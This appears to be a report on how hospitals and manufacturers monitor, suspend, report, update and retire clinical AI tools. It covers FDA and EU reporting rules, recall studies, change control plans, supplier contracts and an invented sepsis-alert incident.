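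Published results from working programmes are scarce. Conteh and colleagues describe DEPLOYR, a framework for running a hospital's own models inside its record, which tracks AUC, calibration, net benefit and changes in the data. It revealed differences between a model's results on past records and in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites hospital teams that responded to monitoring by changing how cases reached the tool, having a second person read some results, or replacing the model. The review found monitoring more useful when it led to a defined corrective step that someone was responsible for. A drift chart should therefore have a named person who must act on it. Luis and colleagues and Unell and colleagues tested whether monitoring could detect or predict problems, but not whether it protected patients.

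### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA asked for public comment in 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, after a meeting of its digital health advisers in November 2024. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the questions covered performance metrics, evaluation methods, data sources, what should trigger a response, how people interact with the tools, and best practices.

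Hospitals answered that manufacturers should do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association (2025) wrote that developers must be responsible for "the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It argued that hospitals cannot easily find flaws in models whose workings they cannot inspect, and that many rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff for monitoring. It wanted the FDA to set standards for developers, including performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. MedTech Dive reported that the American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to be responsible.

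Device makers opposed new monitoring duties. The trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance after sale, and that duplicating them could undermine safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring. That argument is weak because the model that Michigan switched off in April 2020 had not changed, and the laboratory fault that lasted six months would have affected a locked score as badly as any other.

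The manufacturers' better argument is that monitoring is difficult for them in practice. A developer may know its model's inputs and scores, but the later diagnosis, the antibiotics given and the nurse's response are in the hospital's records. Privacy law and contracts limit what the hospital can share, and a developer with hundreds of customers cannot review all their patients' charts. The hospital has the outcomes but often has nobody who can analyse them, and it cannot see whether the same model is failing at other hospitals.

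Owens and colleagues point out that hospitals also have little incentive to build systems that detect harms, because they are not always liable for harms they never knew about. Developers have a similar conflict of interest. Most of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* thought that vendors and health care providers should share the work of monitoring. One objected to leaving vendors "to mark their own homework". Two thought a hospital that gives a company expert feedback should get something in return, such as a discount or paid research time.

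The American Hospital Association also asked the FDA to exempt decision support tools from monitoring standards, partly because some are used for only a few months. The FDA's device authority already excludes Non-Device CDS, which makes the hospital's own monitoring more important for those tools.

Patients wanted measures that neither side had emphasized. Andrea Downing, who leads the patient group the Light Collective, told the FDA that when a tool makes errors, patients experience extra visits, extra tests and confusion about a changed care plan. A hospital could count some of these itself, such as the blood tests that follow false sepsis alerts.

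It seems most workable to divide monitoring according to who holds the information. The hospital would check its data feed, review a sample of charts and track how staff respond. The developer would combine results from many hospitals, look for faults that no single hospital could detect, and warn all its customers. This can be done without sending patient records to anyone. On the platform that Luis and colleagues tested, each trust processed its own data and shared only aggregated results. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes the platform. Small hospitals would still need money or staff to take part.

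A neutral organisation might help with this monitoring, which neither a manufacturer nor a single hospital can do well alone. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a non-profit, has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating how AI devices perform over time in clinical use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced this on 18 November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for American hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or list of participants, and the details come from his remarks rather than from the FDA.

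The contract will produce a framework, but the FDA would have to take further steps to require its use. In its August 2026 discussion paper, it suggested accepting less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring. Until the FDA requires the framework, that approach depends on work that many hospitals and developers have yet to organise. Schabacker advised hospitals to settle before launch who may override a tool, who may suspend it across a unit and who decides that it is safe to use again.

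## Incidents, updates and switching a tool off

When a control chart or a nurse's complaint suggests that a tool has gone wrong, someone has to decide whether staff should go on using it, usually before anyone knows the cause. A hospital might divide the decisions as follows and, as Health Data Management suggests, use drills and incident reviews to test whether the arrangement works:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need |
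|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The clinician treating the patient | No permission, only a clinical reason |
| Suspend the tool on one unit | The senior nurse or doctor on duty, at any hour | A reasonable suspicion |
| Suspend it across the hospital | The clinical software lead on call | A fault that could affect every unit, such as a broken data feed |
| Approve its return | The software committee's chair, with a clinician from the affected unit | A known cause, a repair and a test on live data |

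Suspending a tool should be much easier than restoring it. Staff can reverse a needless suspension within the hour, but restoring the tool too early exposes patients to the fault again. For the same reason, the person who repaired the tool should not be the only one to approve its return. The hospital's own IT staff also need a way to hide the tool's output, because the developer may be unreachable at 3 am.

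A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert also loses its correct warnings. In the Boston test, Epic's alert flagged 62% of septic patients. Nurses therefore need a substitute, such as a bedside check of vital signs every four hours. They also need to know that the alert is off, because they may otherwise assume that a patient without an alert is at low risk. The quality team should review patients whom the tool scored while it was faulty. With a language model, the hospital may be able to switch off suggested diagnoses and keep the chart search.

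Ardic and Dinc offer templates that link each monitoring measure to a set action and name who is responsible for it. They describe the templates as illustrative and not yet validated, but a hospital could adapt them faster than it could write its own.

### What the law requires people to report

If the tool is a medical device, the manufacturer and the hospital both have duties under the FDA's device reporting rules. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain that a device can contribute to an injury through poor design, inadequate labelling or user error as well as through a malfunction. The main deadlines run from the day the organisation learns of the event:

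| Event | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Death that the device may have caused or contributed to | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days |
| Serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days, or the FDA if it does not know the manufacturer |
| Malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Tells the FDA within 30 days | May report voluntarily |
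| Reportable event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | Tells the FDA within 5 working days | No separate duty |

Individual clinicians and patients may also report to the FDA, as Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* notes.

In the EU, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The EU definition of an incident covers a decline in a device's performance as well as a malfunction. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks, which makes the EU rules better suited than the American ones to catching a gradual decline in performance. Under the MDR, member states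 need only encourage hospitals to report, though some national laws require it.

### Tools outside the reporting rules

These duties apply only to devices. Suppose a readmission score that qualifies as Non-Device CDS wrongly labels a patient as low risk, the doctor discharges the patient early, and the patient dies at home. Neither the developer nor the hospital has to report the death to the FDA. The agency also does not intend to enforce the duties for tools under enforcement discretion. It is unsettled whether a tool that a hospital built itself is a device, and therefore whether the duties apply to it.

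The reporting gap follows a distinction that the FDA drew for a different purpose. If the cancer and depression tools in its examples both recommended the wrong drug and patients were seriously harmed, only the depression tool's manufacturer would have to report it, because only that tool is a device. Better disclosure makes an error easier for a doctor to catch, but it doesn't tell other hospitals about errors that doctors missed.

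Voluntary reporting can fill part of this gap. In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools used in patient care, whether or not the tool is a device. ECRI investigates reports and tells the senders what it found. If it finds a hazard in a specific device, it notifies the manufacturer and may publish an alert, according to its *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. ECRI can encourage a correction but has no power to order one.

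AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 quality, safety, risk and compliance leaders, nearly a third of whom had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. The survey is small and depends on what these leaders had heard about, so it cannot establish an error rate, but it suggests that mistakes are common enough for a reporting network to be useful.

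### Why wrong predictions rarely become reports

Babic and colleagues linked 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to 943 reports in MAUDE, the agency's database of device problems, from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. Reporters classified 857 events (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Neither death report contained any sign that the device was to blame.

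The labels are unreliable in other ways. One patient had a normal result from HeartFlow, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, and later needed urgent treatment for severe chest pain. The company reported an injury but, after investigating, blamed an analyst's mistake. Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. The database also doesn't record how often staff use each device, so a large number of reports may only mean that a product is widely used or that its maker reports problems diligently.

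The more basic difficulty is that a wrong prediction is not necessarily a fault. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given that 80% estimate have the disease, something is wrong, but no single case would reveal it.

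A sepsis alert has the same problem. With a sensitivity of 62%, it misses 38 of every 100 septic patients, and if drift lowers the sensitivity to 40%, it misses 60. In their charts, the 22 extra patients look like the other 38, so nobody has a reason to report them. By contrast, the only two reports about one remote monitoring platform concerned emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff, a failure anyone can recognise. Doctors who find a tool useless tend to ignore it rather than report it.

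The American Hospital Association told the FDA that its report form lets people choose only malfunction, injury or death, and suggested adding fields for algorithmic stability and for differences between training data and real patients. Babic and colleagues go further and propose that manufacturers report changes in training data, conditions of use and performance every three months. Regular reporting seems the better remedy, because a clinician filling in a form about one patient cannot see drift. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE in May, but it will not help much if people submit the same information.

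### Recalls

A software recall often means a correction or a warning to users, and the hospital may have nothing to send back. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the reason for 109 of these events.

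Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is partly because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. Even allowing for this, the risk was highest in the first year, when about 3.4% of devices had a first recall, compared with roughly 1.5% a year over the next two. A hospital that buys a newly cleared tool should therefore monitor it most closely in the first year.

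*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The most commonly recorded problem was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Software sold on its own had a lower recall rate (14 of 664, or 2.1%) than software combined with hardware (29 of 239, or 12.1%). The study also found 179 European field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a correction, for 39 of the devices.

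Both studies link recalls to weak evidence. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren and colleagues found recalls among 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for devices with missing study information was 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52), which is compatible with no difference. But they adjusted for problems that users later reported, which may result from poor testing, so the adjustment could hide a real effect. A buyer can reasonably treat a missing study as a warning sign, but neither analysis proves that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

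*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of cleared AI devices had reported adverse events, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. This is weak evidence that AI devices are safer, because wrong predictions rarely lead to a report.

### Changes that the FDA has approved in advance

Retraining is a common remedy for drift, but a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the three parts of such a plan. The right-hand column gives an example of each part from an invented plan for a sepsis alert.

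| Part | What it must contain | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance expected of each | Retrain the model once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs and the same intended use |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against pass marks set in advance, and release the update | Test on stays from hospitals that supplied no training data; require a sensitivity of at least 79% and a specificity of at least 89%, with no age group losing more than five points |
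| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks | The model may learn to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis, so check its accuracy before the first antibiotic order |

If the retrained model had a sensitivity of 77%, the manufacturer could not release it under this plan. Extending the alert to children would also fall outside the plan and would probably need a new submission. The FDA warns that selling a device after departing from its plan would generally be illegal.

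The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, and explain how users will learn of modifications, for example through a version history. The public summary should list the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks. The guidance also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

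One recent example is Tempus ECG-PH, software that notifies clinicians of possible pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 21 August 2026 with an authorised plan for changes. The database entry shows only that the plan exists, so a buyer has to look for the permitted changes in the public summary or ask the company. Such plans are still unusual. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 authorisations that quarter, of which 12 had records that referred to a plan.

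Bayesian Health's sepsis tool has no authorised plan for changing the model, according to its FDA entry. If the tool's accuracy fell and the company wanted to retrain the model, it would probably need another submission, and the first took almost fourteen months. In the meantime, a hospital might have to change the alert threshold, if the labelling allows, or suspend the alert.

A plan replaces a submission to the FDA, but it does not replace the hospital's own testing. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size use the alert, and retraining raises its average sensitivity from 78% to 80%. Sensitivity at one hospital could still fall from 78% to 66%. The update would pass the manufacturer's test, and that hospital would discover the drop only by running the new version silently beside the old one.

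### When another company replaces the model

A manufacturer that retrains its own sepsis model decides what changes and when, but a company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's language model may control neither, because the model's owner can update or withdraw it. A change control plan suits such a tool badly, since the company has to describe changes that the model's owner has yet to design. The company could perhaps promise to adopt a new version only after the finished tool passes a fixed set of tests.

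The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper gives options for handling changes to generative devices, ranging from recording the changes in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before making them, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). None would help a hospital whose tool is not a device, so its main protection is the contract.

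| Contract term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The supplier names the exact model version and keeps the tool on it until an agreed date | An unannounced replacement |
| At least 90 days' notice before the version changes, with access to both versions | Having no time to compare them |
| Notice of changes to the instructions, search step and safety filters | A change in the answers when the model is the same |
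| A right to return to the old version while it is available | Being stuck with a worse one |
| A right to suspend the tool without penalty | Pressure to keep using a faulty tool because the hospital has paid for it |
| Prompt notice of serious errors at other customers | Discovering a known fault through a patient's injury |

The hospital also needs version controls of its own. Its log should record the model, instructions and search settings that produced each answer. Before any switch, staff should rerun the fixed test set. They should then release the new version on one ward first and keep the old one ready to restore. Even a change that seems purely technical can matter a great deal, as compressing the model did in the Finnish study of health records.

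A hospital can stay on one version only temporarily, because suppliers eventually stop supporting old models. Security repairs may also be too urgent for 90 days' notice. The contract can allow emergency changes if the supplier tells the hospital the same day, and the hospital can then restrict the tool until the tests are complete.

### Retiring a tool

A hospital should retire a tool when its performance stays below the agreed minimum and nobody can fix it, or when the supplier stops maintaining it. It should also retire a tool if staff ignore the output, if a better tool is available, or if reviewing the output takes more time than the benefit justifies. Sometimes the reason is simply that the hospital needed the tool for only a few months. Giving every tool an expiry date at adoption would require someone to justify keeping it.

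Before switching a tool off, the hospital should find any procedures that depend on it and tell staff the date. For example, if a policy tells nurses to screen for sepsis when the alert appears, removing the alert would leave them with no instruction to screen. After the switch-off, the hospital should check whether patients wait longer for antibiotics. It should keep the logs for as long as a patient could sue.

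### A sepsis alert fails overnight

In this invented incident, the alert is a medical device with no change control plan, and the hospital receives about 50 alerts a week.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10 pm | A laboratory system update renames the field for white blood cell counts. The sepsis tool stops receiving them, treats the missing values as normal and gives scores that are too low. |
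| Tuesday, 7 am | The daily input check shows that almost every patient lacks a count. The analyst calls the clinical software lead. |
| 7:20 am | The lead suspends the alert across the hospital. A banner in the record tells staff that scores since 10 pm are unreliable and that the absence of an alert means nothing. Nurses start four-hourly bedside checks. |
| 8 am | The analyst recalculates the night's scores with the correct counts. Four patients should have triggered an alert. Three already have antibiotics. The fourth, a 71-year-old woman, has septic shock and goes to intensive care. |
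| 10 am | IT staff save the scores, inputs, threshold and software version before anyone repairs the feed. The woman's doctor tells her family about the missed alert. |
| Wednesday | IT staff repair the feed. The tool runs silently while the analyst compares its scores with those from before the fault. |
| By the following week | The missing alert may have contributed to a serious injury, so the hospital reports it to the manufacturer within its 10 working days. If the woman dies, it must tell the FDA too. It also sends a report to ECRI. |
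| Day 9 | Inputs and scores look normal. The committee chair and a ward doctor approve the alert's return to one ward, and to the rest of the hospital two days later. |
| Within 30 days of the hospital's report | The manufacturer reports to the FDA. It proposes that the tool show "no score" when a count is missing, and assesses whether that change needs a new submission. |
| Day 30 | The committee reviews the incident. From now on, the laboratory must warn the software lead before it changes any field that a clinical tool reads. |
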